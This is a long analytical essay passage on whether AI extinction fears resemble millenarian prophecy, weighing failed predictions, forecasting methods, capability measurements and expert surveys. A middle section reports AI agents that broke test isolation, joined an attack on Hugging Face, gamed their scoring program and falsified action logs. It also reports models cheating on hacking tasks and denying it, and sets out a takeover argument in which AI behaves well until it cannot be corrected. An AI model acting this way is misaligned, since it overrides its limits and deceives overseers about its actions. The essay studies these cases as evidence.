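His argument is weaker on nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight for years and starve billions of people. He says that observations have contradicted the models, and cites smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 that cleared faster than predicted. Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported in Science in 2019 that the smoke did clear about 40% sooner than a standard model had calculated. They also found that sunlight heated the soot and lifted the smoke from 12 to 23 kilometres, the mechanism that nuclear winter depends on. Specialists still disagree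 about how much soot a nuclear war would send up. A team at Los Alamos concluded in 2018 that a regional nuclear war would put little soot in the stratosphere, whereas Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Nobody has fought such a war, so predictions about its effects have not failed, although predictions that it would come by a certain date have.

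Landau-Taylor calls the popular belief that climate change will make the planet uninhabitable baseless, but he expects "moderate problems" from several degrees of warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, doesn't predict human extinction either. But it describes the likely effects of that much warming as severe and partly irreversible, and few climate scientists would call them moderate.

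His list therefore mixes predictions that failed, predictions whose date hasn't come, and predictions about the effects of a war that never happened. "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies" belongs with the last kind, since nobody has built it.

### What fifty failures are worth

Suppose a critic compiles a list of 50 predictions of the end and counts every one as a failure. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its past record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no successes in 50 predictions, the chance that the next one comes true is 1/52, or about 1.9%.

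The rule follows from a simple starting assumption. Let *p* be the unknown chance that a prediction of this kind comes true, and treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely at first. The probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50, so low values of *p* explain the record better and deserve more weight. The weighted average of *p* is then

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^50 d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^50 d*p* = 1/(51 × 52) ÷ 1/51 = 1/52

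with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A critic can object that the starting assumption is generous to prophets, because it gives the first prediction an even chance of being right. Another common starting assumption, which the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed, gives about 1% instead. Either figure is low for most purposes and very high for the death of everyone.

The rule also requires a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is, and the estimate varies enormously with the set chosen. The lists of 50 and 500 prophecies in the table below are hypothetical. The eight technological alarms are Landau-Taylor's main cases before AI, counting nuclear blast, fallout and nuclear winter separately.

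| Reference class | Cases | Came true | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction in each year since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 200,000 | 0 | 0.0005% |
| Religious and secular prophecies of the end | 500 | 0 | 0.2% |
| The critic's list | 50 | 0 | 1.9% |
| Landau-Taylor's technological alarms | 8 | 0 | 10% |
| Extinction after someone builds a superintelligence | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Extinction of human species that *Homo sapiens* met | 3 | 3 | 80% |

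The last row is a class a pessimist might choose. Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small humans of Flores all disappeared around the time *Homo sapiens* spread into their territory, though researchers dispute the reasons. Three cases are very few, and an AI system is not a species of human, but prophecies drawn from the Book of Revelation are also a poor comparison for AI.

There is no neutral way to choose the reference class. Past predictions are useful for judging how far to trust people who predict the end, because the same habits of exaggeration may be at work each time, but they are a poor guide to the danger itself, since a failed prophecy about a comet has no bearing on what a machine would do. The 50 cases are also weaker evidence about forecasters than their number suggests, because many of the forecasters borrowed from one another. Ehrlich, for example, also helped to organise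 the campaign about nuclear winter. Laplace's rule can supply at most a starting probability, which evidence about AI should then raise or lower by Bayes' rule.

### Nobody would record a success

A list of predicted extinctions could never include a success, because nobody would be left to write it down. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* therefore warns against taking comfort from past failures. This objection doesn't apply to predictions that civilisation will collapse, since a collapse would leave survivors, and Baldwin, Ehrlich and most of the others on Landau-Taylor's list were predicting collapse. The objection still needs an answer for predictions of extinction.

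Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue mathematically in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on the historical record will systematically underestimate how often natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes happen. The title refers to the possible histories that nobody could observe because they end with everyone dead.

In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The probability of a quiet period is 0.5, and the probability of an eruption that people survive is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. Humanity therefore survives a given period with probability 0.55. Survivors looking back will tend to see eruptions in 0.05/0.55 of past periods, or one in eleven, although the true rate is 5.5 times higher.

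Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but thinks it leaves out half of the evidence. If eruptions were that common, people would almost certainly be dead by now, so their survival is a reason to think that eruptions are rare. In a small calculation that combines the two effects, survivors find exactly one eruption in the past eleven periods and want to know whether the true rate is one in two or one in eleven.

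| Probability of | If the true rate is 1/2 | If the true rate is 1/11 | Rate favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Seeing one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Surviving and seeing one eruption | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

The anthropic shadow appears in the second row, where the record favours the higher rate. But the first row outweighs the second, so overall the survivors should trust the frequency they observe. Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance. Her existence never depended on volcanoes, so she can take the observed frequency at face value. A human who studies the same record knows everything the Martian knows about Earth. The human's only extra information is "I am the human and not the Martian", which has no bearing on how often volcanoes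 erupt.

Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from facts about who they are, and Thomas admits that one step of his argument depends on how that dispute is resolved. I don't see the same problem with his basic point, that evidence still counts even if the person who has it could not have had different evidence.

If Thomas is right, critics can count humanity's survival as evidence that past dangers were small, but it is evidence only about dangers people have already lived through. Thomas opens by noting that there is little evidence about catastrophes of a new kind, and humanity has never faced a superintelligence.

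### Warnings that people acted on

Some predictions fail because people believe them and act to prevent them from coming true. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to phase out the gases, and the layer is now slowly recovering. In a 2009 simulation of a world without the agreement, Paul Newman and colleagues found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

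Landau-Taylor cites the replacement of these gases as an example of industry solving its problems. He also says that most wealthy countries made factories install cleaner equipment in the 1970s. Those laws were passed partly because of the warnings, so it seems odd to hold the outcome against the people who gave the warnings.

It is harder to tell whether the Millennium Bug was a false alarm or a disaster that repairs prevented. Sceptics point out that Italy and South Korea spent far less on repairs than the United States or Britain and also had few failures. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs that American suppliers had already made. The case that Ehrlich's warning helped prevent the famines he predicted is weaker, because farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the new high-yield wheat before his book came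 out.

How much these cases change the induction depends on the question. Suppose people averted ten of the critic's 50 disasters. Someone who drops those ten as uninformative has 40 failures left, and Laplace's rule gives 1/42, or 2.4%, which is hardly a change. But a government deciding whether to act wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. For that purpose, the ten count as correct predictions, and the rule gives 11/52, or 21%. The number ten is invented, and losing the ozone layer would have been a disaster but probably not an extinction. Still, a record of failed predictions can look reassuring partly because earlier generations were worried enough to act.

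### Whether the prediction can fail

Andreessen complained in 2023 that nobody would tell him what observation could prove the pessimists wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They expected Yudkowsky and Soares's book to be full of evidence and found that it was not. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and write that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay replied that Yudkowsky had long ago answered people who accept only empirical evidence.

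Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is falsifiable in principle. They would be wrong if a company built a superintelligence with present methods and people were still living comfortably alongside it decades later. But that test could kill everyone, so any useful evidence has to come before it.

Tests of how present AI systems behave can supply some of that evidence, but only if pessimists accept that certain results would make them less worried. Someone who takes bad behaviour as proof of danger, and good behaviour as proof that the system is hiding its goals, holds a belief that no test result could count against. Under Bayes' rule, if bad behaviour raises the probability of catastrophe, good behaviour must lower it, though perhaps only a little. Yudkowsky made the same point about evidence in general in a 2007 essay, so his readers can fairly hold him to that standard.

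Optimists can make the same mistake. Someone who believes that companies will always fix AI's faults in time can count every repaired fault as confirmation, until one appears that nobody can repair.

Dates make a forecast easier to check, and Landau-Taylor notes that Yudkowsky deliberately gives none. Anthropic, however, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates that prediction precisely enough to be checked and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better to include intermediate predictions that could be checked sooner. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so even a correct one would not show that AI will kill anyone.

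### When prophecy fails

Critics sometimes expect AI pessimists to become more fervent when doom doesn't arrive. This idea comes largely from one book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, but flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

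No saucers came. Early that morning Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, members who had previously avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief they have invested in clashes with what they see. Persuading others was supposedly a way to relieve that discomfort.

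Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found that, contrary to the book's account, the group had been recruiting for months. Martin reported messages in April 1954 telling her to look for followers. That September, a magazine printed a letter about the flood, although the book says that none of the letter's fifty or more recipients published it. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. The book treats this as part of a quiet period, but describes a similar lecture she gave a visiting airman on 18 December as energetic recruiting.

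The group then broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. The observers had also influenced the group. Martin's followers treated one of them, Riecken, as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry, and she wrote the new message just after he came back into the house and announced that his doubts had gone.

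Kelly concludes that the psychologists knew their account was false. Baggio and Amouroux (2026), in *When Criticism Fails*, think the archive can't establish this. They quote notes in which Riecken repeatedly declined to deliver or interpret messages, and they suggest that a sarcastic remark he made at four in the morning that night was a lapse due to tiredness. Strong commitment to a theory could have misled the psychologists without any intention to deceive. But Baggio and Amouroux accept that the book may well be distorted, and their reply doesn't challenge most of Kelly's evidence about the group.

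The evidence from other groups is mixed. The sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed it in 1999. He warned against relying on Martin's tiny group, which contained so many researchers, and thought Festinger had overemphasized recruiting. But he agreed that many groups survive a failed prophecy. They usually explain away the failure by saying that the event took place on a spiritual plane, that God was testing them or that somebody had miscalculated.

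Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, disputes even this. He argues that scholars find surviving groups more easily than dead ones, and that most groups in the published case studies collapsed. One Canadian group that Dawson listed as a survivor had already ceased to exist, according to the source Dawson used. Other studies also report losses. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, followed a Baha'i sect whose members entered fallout shelters on 29 April 1980 to await a nuclear war. An earlier study of the sect found that the failed prediction had reduced its membership and enthusiasm. *When Rituals Fail* recalls that many Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ's return in 1844, left disillusioned. But the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members, grew out of those who stayed.

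So believers do not always become more committed after a prediction fails. They can also give up a date but keep the outlook behind it. Martin, for example, continued to report messages from space for the rest of her life. An AI pessimist could likewise abandon a forecast for 2027 and remain just as sure of eventual doom. Whether that would be unreasonable depends on how much of the case for doom rested on the date.

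### Forecasts that move both ways

The best-known dated forecast about AI is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research, and in one of the two endings they kill everyone. The forecasters called 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2028 to 2032.

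The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, which made it easy to see them as prophets postponing the end. By the end of that year the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds of an "automated coder" by late 2029, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it to write software. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he brought the date forward to mid-2028, and the group reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. Its mid-2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier again. Its November 2026 update shortened the forecasts sharply, and everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate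 that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

The AI Futures Project's revisions differ from those of failed prophets in timing and cause, although a forecaster who says "our model was wrong" can sound like a preacher who says that somebody miscalculated. After a prophecy has failed, a group can only choose a later date or reinterpret the event. The AI Futures Project changed its dates before they arrived, in response to measurements, and not always in the direction that would protect its reputation. People who are trying to be accurate behave this way, but their forecasts can still be wrong. Estimates that move by more than a year within a few months are not precise, and if a group revises its forecast every quarter, its errors may go unnoticed unless somebody keeps the old versions and scores them.

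Readers will at least be able to check the November forecast soon. If 2027 ends without such an AI system, and without a deliberate slowdown to explain its absence, an outcome the forecasters called likely will not have happened. Readers can then see whether the forecasters become less confident or only choose another year.

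## The reply that the comparison ignores the evidence

Defenders of AI fears usually answer the comparison with religion by pointing to evidence. They say that prophecy rests on revelation, whereas the case that AI is dangerous rests on arguments and observations that anyone can examine, so critics who only classify the belief have not answered it. That is a fair complaint about critics, but prophets make arguments too. William Miller, the founder of the Millerites, dated Christ's return by taking a period of 2,300 days from the Book of Daniel, reading each day as a year, and counting forward from 457 BC to 1843. Anyone could check his arithmetic, which was a year out because there is no year zero, but nobody could check his assumptions that Daniel's days stood for years and concerned the Second Coming.

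Defenders therefore have to show what supports each step of their argument. AI can cause a catastrophe only if it becomes far more capable than people, acts in ways its developers didn't intend, and does so on a scale that people can neither stop nor survive. Researchers have good measurements of capability and a growing record of AI misconduct, but they have not observed the last step.

### How capable AI has become

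METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives skilled people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

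Outsiders can examine much of this work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size equals about four months of progress, so it hardly affects the argument. A more serious possibility is that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too. The data didn't allow ErnestScribbler to test this.

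The gains are much less certain on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models' test designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" a year ago. The gap probably exists because companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard where nobody can quickly say what a correct answer is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives the same reason for doubting that the recent acceleration is general. This weakness matters to the argument about catastrophe because outwitting a government is also a task with no quick way to identify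 a correct answer.

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that some people treat METR's chart as evidence that the apocalypse is near, although the chart doesn't measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. A highly capable system could be perfectly obedient.

### Conduct that nobody intended

The best-documented case of disobedience began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

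Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how that program worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined it anyway. They also worked on ways to falsify records of their actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. Much of this effort was unnecessary because OpenAI had apparently never built the check the agents were trying to evade.

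A sceptic can accurately describe the incident as a badly run test, with leaky isolation and tasks that nobody could solve. Nothing in METR's account suggests hostility to people, but the pessimists' argument never required it. They had predicted for years that a system might pursue an ordinary goal by harmful means and hide what it was doing, and here the goal was a passing mark. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last, a judgement that goes well beyond the investigation's findings. Nobody outside OpenAI has yet established what in the agents' training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this is one of the questions METR wants independent investigators to pursue after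 such incidents.

Similar behaviour has appeared in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reported in July that all five models AISI tested had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described agents taking unauthorised actions online during another British evaluation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two of its predecessors. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks, but it simulated the whole environment, so nobody was harmed.

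The newest results are more encouraging. In December the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It put each model through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

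| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models are among those that cheat least in this table, which suggests that cheating doesn't come automatically with capability and that developers can do a lot to reduce it. Anyone who counted the July attack as evidence of danger has to count these rates as evidence against it. They can give the rates little weight, though, because a model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, and a rate of 0.8% would still mean 8,000 cases in a million similar runs.

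Cawley (2026) quotes the inference that gives the piece its title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Most pessimists would accept this inference, and it has some support. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in worse ways. But a model that deletes a colleague's file is still very far from one that would kill everyone.

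### From misconduct to catastrophe

The rest of the case for catastrophe depends on argument. Besides resisting shutdown, a system with the wrong goals could gain by acquiring money and computing power, and by behaving well until its developers could no longer correct it. The developers would then see good test results, deploy the system throughout the economy, and get their first clear sign of trouble too late to act on it.

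In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who then worked for a foundation that funds AI safety research, broke this argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table's last column is a rough judgement of the evidence since then.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Evidence since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build highly capable AI agents that plan | 65% | Strong |
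| They have strong incentives to deploy them | 80% | Strong |
| It is much harder to build agents that don't seek power in unintended ways than agents that do but still look useful | 40% | Mixed |
| Some deployed agents seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | None |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | None |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Mostly a question of values |

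Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Suppose that progress since then has made the first two premises certain. The other four still multiply to only about 10%. If the July attack and similar incidents also persuaded someone to double the third premise, to 80%, the result would be about 20%. These are large numbers for a catastrophe, but they depend heavily on the fourth and fifth premises, which nobody has observed. Even the fifth is about humanity losing power and not about everyone dying.

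In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz moves very quickly from evidence of faster AI progress to a warning of catastrophe. He discusses METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By his summary, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a wide plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. He then writes that if AI begins to improve itself this soon, it is "likely to cause everyone to die", though he allows that it might go well. The claim about deaths depends on the argument above, which someone can reject while accepting all of METR's figures.

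*Why They Disagree* lists many of the reasons people reject it. One common objection is that people want to survive and dominate because they evolved, whereas AI is designed and has no such drives. This objection looks weaker now, because the July agents had not evolved either, yet they started hacking just to get a passing mark. Another objection is that people can supervise AI and switch it off. That is true of present systems, but supervisors need accurate records, and the July agents were learning to falsify them.

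Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, expects AI to improve gradually and spread widely, so that people attacked by one AI system will have others at least as clever to defend them. He points out that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy replies that nobody gets a second chance after extinction, and compares permanent control of a superintelligence to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century. He is right that people had to survive to build each of those countermeasures. But his software comparison shows only that nobody can guarantee safety, which is also true of aircraft, and it doesn't establish how likely a failure is.

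Other critics doubt that AI can improve itself explosively, because fixing one part of a complicated system exposes a bottleneck somewhere else. METR saw no such bottleneck at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, but one could still appear.

The objection that bears most directly on extinction, which only one speaker in the catalogue makes, is that AI depends on power stations, factories and repair crews. An AI that brought down civilisation would therefore soon stop working, and some people would outlive it. Pessimists usually answer that a clever system would wait until robots could do the work people do now. That is possible, but it adds another step to the argument, and the wait would give people more time to notice the danger.

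### What the experts expect

Since nobody can observe the last steps, people often rely on expert opinion. The best-known survey is by AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the rationalist community. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. It gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One version asked about AI advances in general, another specified that people would be unable to control AI, and another asked about the next 100 years.

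In two smaller studies, people answered similar questions and then debated their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, for about two months of discussion. The table gives the final estimates from each study.

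| Respondents | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | 10% | 19% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same as the first, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
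| 11 worried participants, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | – |
| 11 sceptical participants, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | – |

The survey answers are not very coherent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the second question, about loss of control, should get a lower answer than the first, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. Answers about timing were just as sensitive to wording. When AI Impacts asked about machines outperforming people at every task, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, but when it asked about machines being able to do every occupation, the date was 2116.

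Still, the survey makes it hard to dismiss the worry as a fringe belief. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, though people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, which would inflate those figures. In a much smaller survey of 111 AI experts, which Severin Field published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. They may be calm because they haven't heard the argument, or they may not have studied it because they find it far-fetched.

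Neither the AI specialists nor the superforecasters have a record of predicting extinctions. In the tournament, both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to put less trust in their low estimates of capability, but it doesn't show that they underestimated the danger. Most of these estimates date from 2022 and 2023, before AI agents could do a day's work or attack another company, and the same people might answer differently now.

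### Who supplies the evidence

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and had also worked at OpenAI, accused the two companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than ten percent chance of extinction then made headlines, and Hinton told the BBC that the estimate was "not unreasonable".

The science writer Philip Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked where these claims came from. In his October essay for Prospect, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he asks why a junior researcher could start a political scramble by repeating a warning that people had heard for years. He argues that the AI industry imposed the story, drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines, and that politicians and journalists had few means of questioning technologists. According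 to Ball, the companies cultivate a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and imply that AI is dangerous because these men are so brilliant. They also present technical progress as a law of nature, so that nobody considers not building AI. He therefore wants critics to challenge how the industry frames the subject instead of arguing about probabilities.

Ball is right that building a technology doesn't make someone an expert on how societies would respond to it. Most viewers had no reason to care about Hubinger's number except that he worked at Anthropic. The industry may have spread the story and profited from it, but it is much less plausible that the industry imposed it. Ball mentions earlier warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom sold AI for a living. The idea is also older than the companies, since OpenAI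 was founded in 2015. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that machines would probably outstrip human abilities and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in Science that people who start a machine they can't stop had better be sure they gave it the right purpose.

A related complaint, that insiders choose which evidence the public sees, is harder to answer. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, saying the details could help competitors. OpenAI decided which dates METR could investigate after the July attack, and let it publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that it made some drafting and redaction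 decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its conclusions.

The claim that anyone can examine the evidence is only partly true. Anyone can rework the data behind METR's public chart, but outsiders have to take much of the evidence about the companies' own research on trust. That is a good reason to be less certain, but not to expect the hidden evidence to be reassuring. A company that wants to impress investors may exaggerate how powerful its AI is, but a company whose agents have just attacked somebody else has a strong reason to play it down.

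AISI's tests are a partial answer, because the British government pays for them and sells no AI. AISI isn't wholly separate from the industry, since some of its senior researchers used to work for AI companies and it needs those companies' cooperation to test models before release. The pandemic and climate researchers who signed the 2023 statement are further from the industry, but they know less about AI. Warnings from people without a stake show that the worry doesn't depend on company money, but they add no support for the last steps of the argument.

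### Where the two sides actually disagree

The defenders' reply also assumes that critics mostly call the fear a religion and offer no other argument. Some do, but *Why They Disagree* suggests that this is rare among people who discuss AI at length. The paper, by Koçak, Puranam and Truong, used language models to extract the arguments that guests made on 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme about technology and science. It lists 38 optimistic arguments about extinction, which occur 101 times in all. The comparison with religion occurs once. One guest attributed the fear to clever men's anxiety about their status, and two blamed a century of stories about robots. By contrast, ten guests said that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, and eight said that the danger comes from people misusing AI rather than from AI acting on its own.

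The catalogue can't show how common the religious comparison is in newspapers, because guests on a technology podcast probably argue about mechanisms more than essayists do. But it does show that answering the comparison leaves almost all of the case against AI doom unanswered.

The paper also examines where optimists and pessimists contradict each other on extinction. Only 19% of the basic disagreements were about present or past facts, about half the share expected from how often the guests stated facts. Another 40% were about causes and 26% were about forecasts. The two sides mostly accept the same facts about AI and disagree about what those facts will lead to. Another report of misbehaving agents is therefore unlikely to change many minds unless it bears on whether such misbehaviour could grow beyond anyone's control.

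The worried and sceptical participants in the 2023 discussions found one question that would matter to them: whether, by 2030, METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR published a report on related dangers in May 2026. According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR found that agents could secretly start small operations of their own, but that these would not survive a thorough investigation.

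## Which features of millenarian movements go with violence

Calling a movement millenarian often implies that its members may become dangerous, and some millenarians have. Between 2021 and 2023, hundreds of followers of the Kenyan preacher Paul Mackenzie died in a forest near the coast because he had told them to starve themselves and their children to reach heaven before the world ended. But most people who have expected the end of the world have harmed nobody, so the expectation can't explain the deaths by itself. Scholars have looked for other causes mainly since the 1990s, when several groups killed themselves or other people within a few years. They generally count mass suicide as violence, because these groups usually kill their children and some unwilling adults too.

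### Five groups that ended in mass death

Peoples Temple was an American church whose leader, Jim Jones, preached racial equality and communism. He moved about a thousand followers to Jonestown, a farming settlement in the jungle of Guyana. By November 1978, Jones had become addicted to drugs and the settlement was struggling to support itself. That month a congressman, Leo Ryan, came to investigate with reporters and worried relatives. As he was leaving with some defectors, church members shot him and four others dead. Wessinger (1998), in *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, counts 913 people who died in Jonestown that day, including 260 children. Most had drunk cyanide.

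The Branch Davidians, who lived together near Waco, Texas, believed that their leader, David Koresh, would die in the final battle and return to set up God's kingdom. On 28 February 1993 federal agents raided their home to look for illegal machine guns, and four agents and six Davidians died. The FBI besieged the building for 51 days and then used tanks to spray tear gas into it. A fire broke out, and 76 people died. A government inquiry concluded in 2000 that Davidians had started the fire.

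The Order of the Solar Temple, a secretive group in Switzerland, France and Quebec, expected an ecological apocalypse and believed that death would carry its members to a higher existence. In October 1994, 53 members and former members died in Switzerland and Quebec, some by suicide and some by murder. Another 21 died in 1995 and 1997. The order's members were not social outcasts; they included a mayor, a provincial official and senior employees of a public utility, according to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002), a reprint of a December 1999 report.

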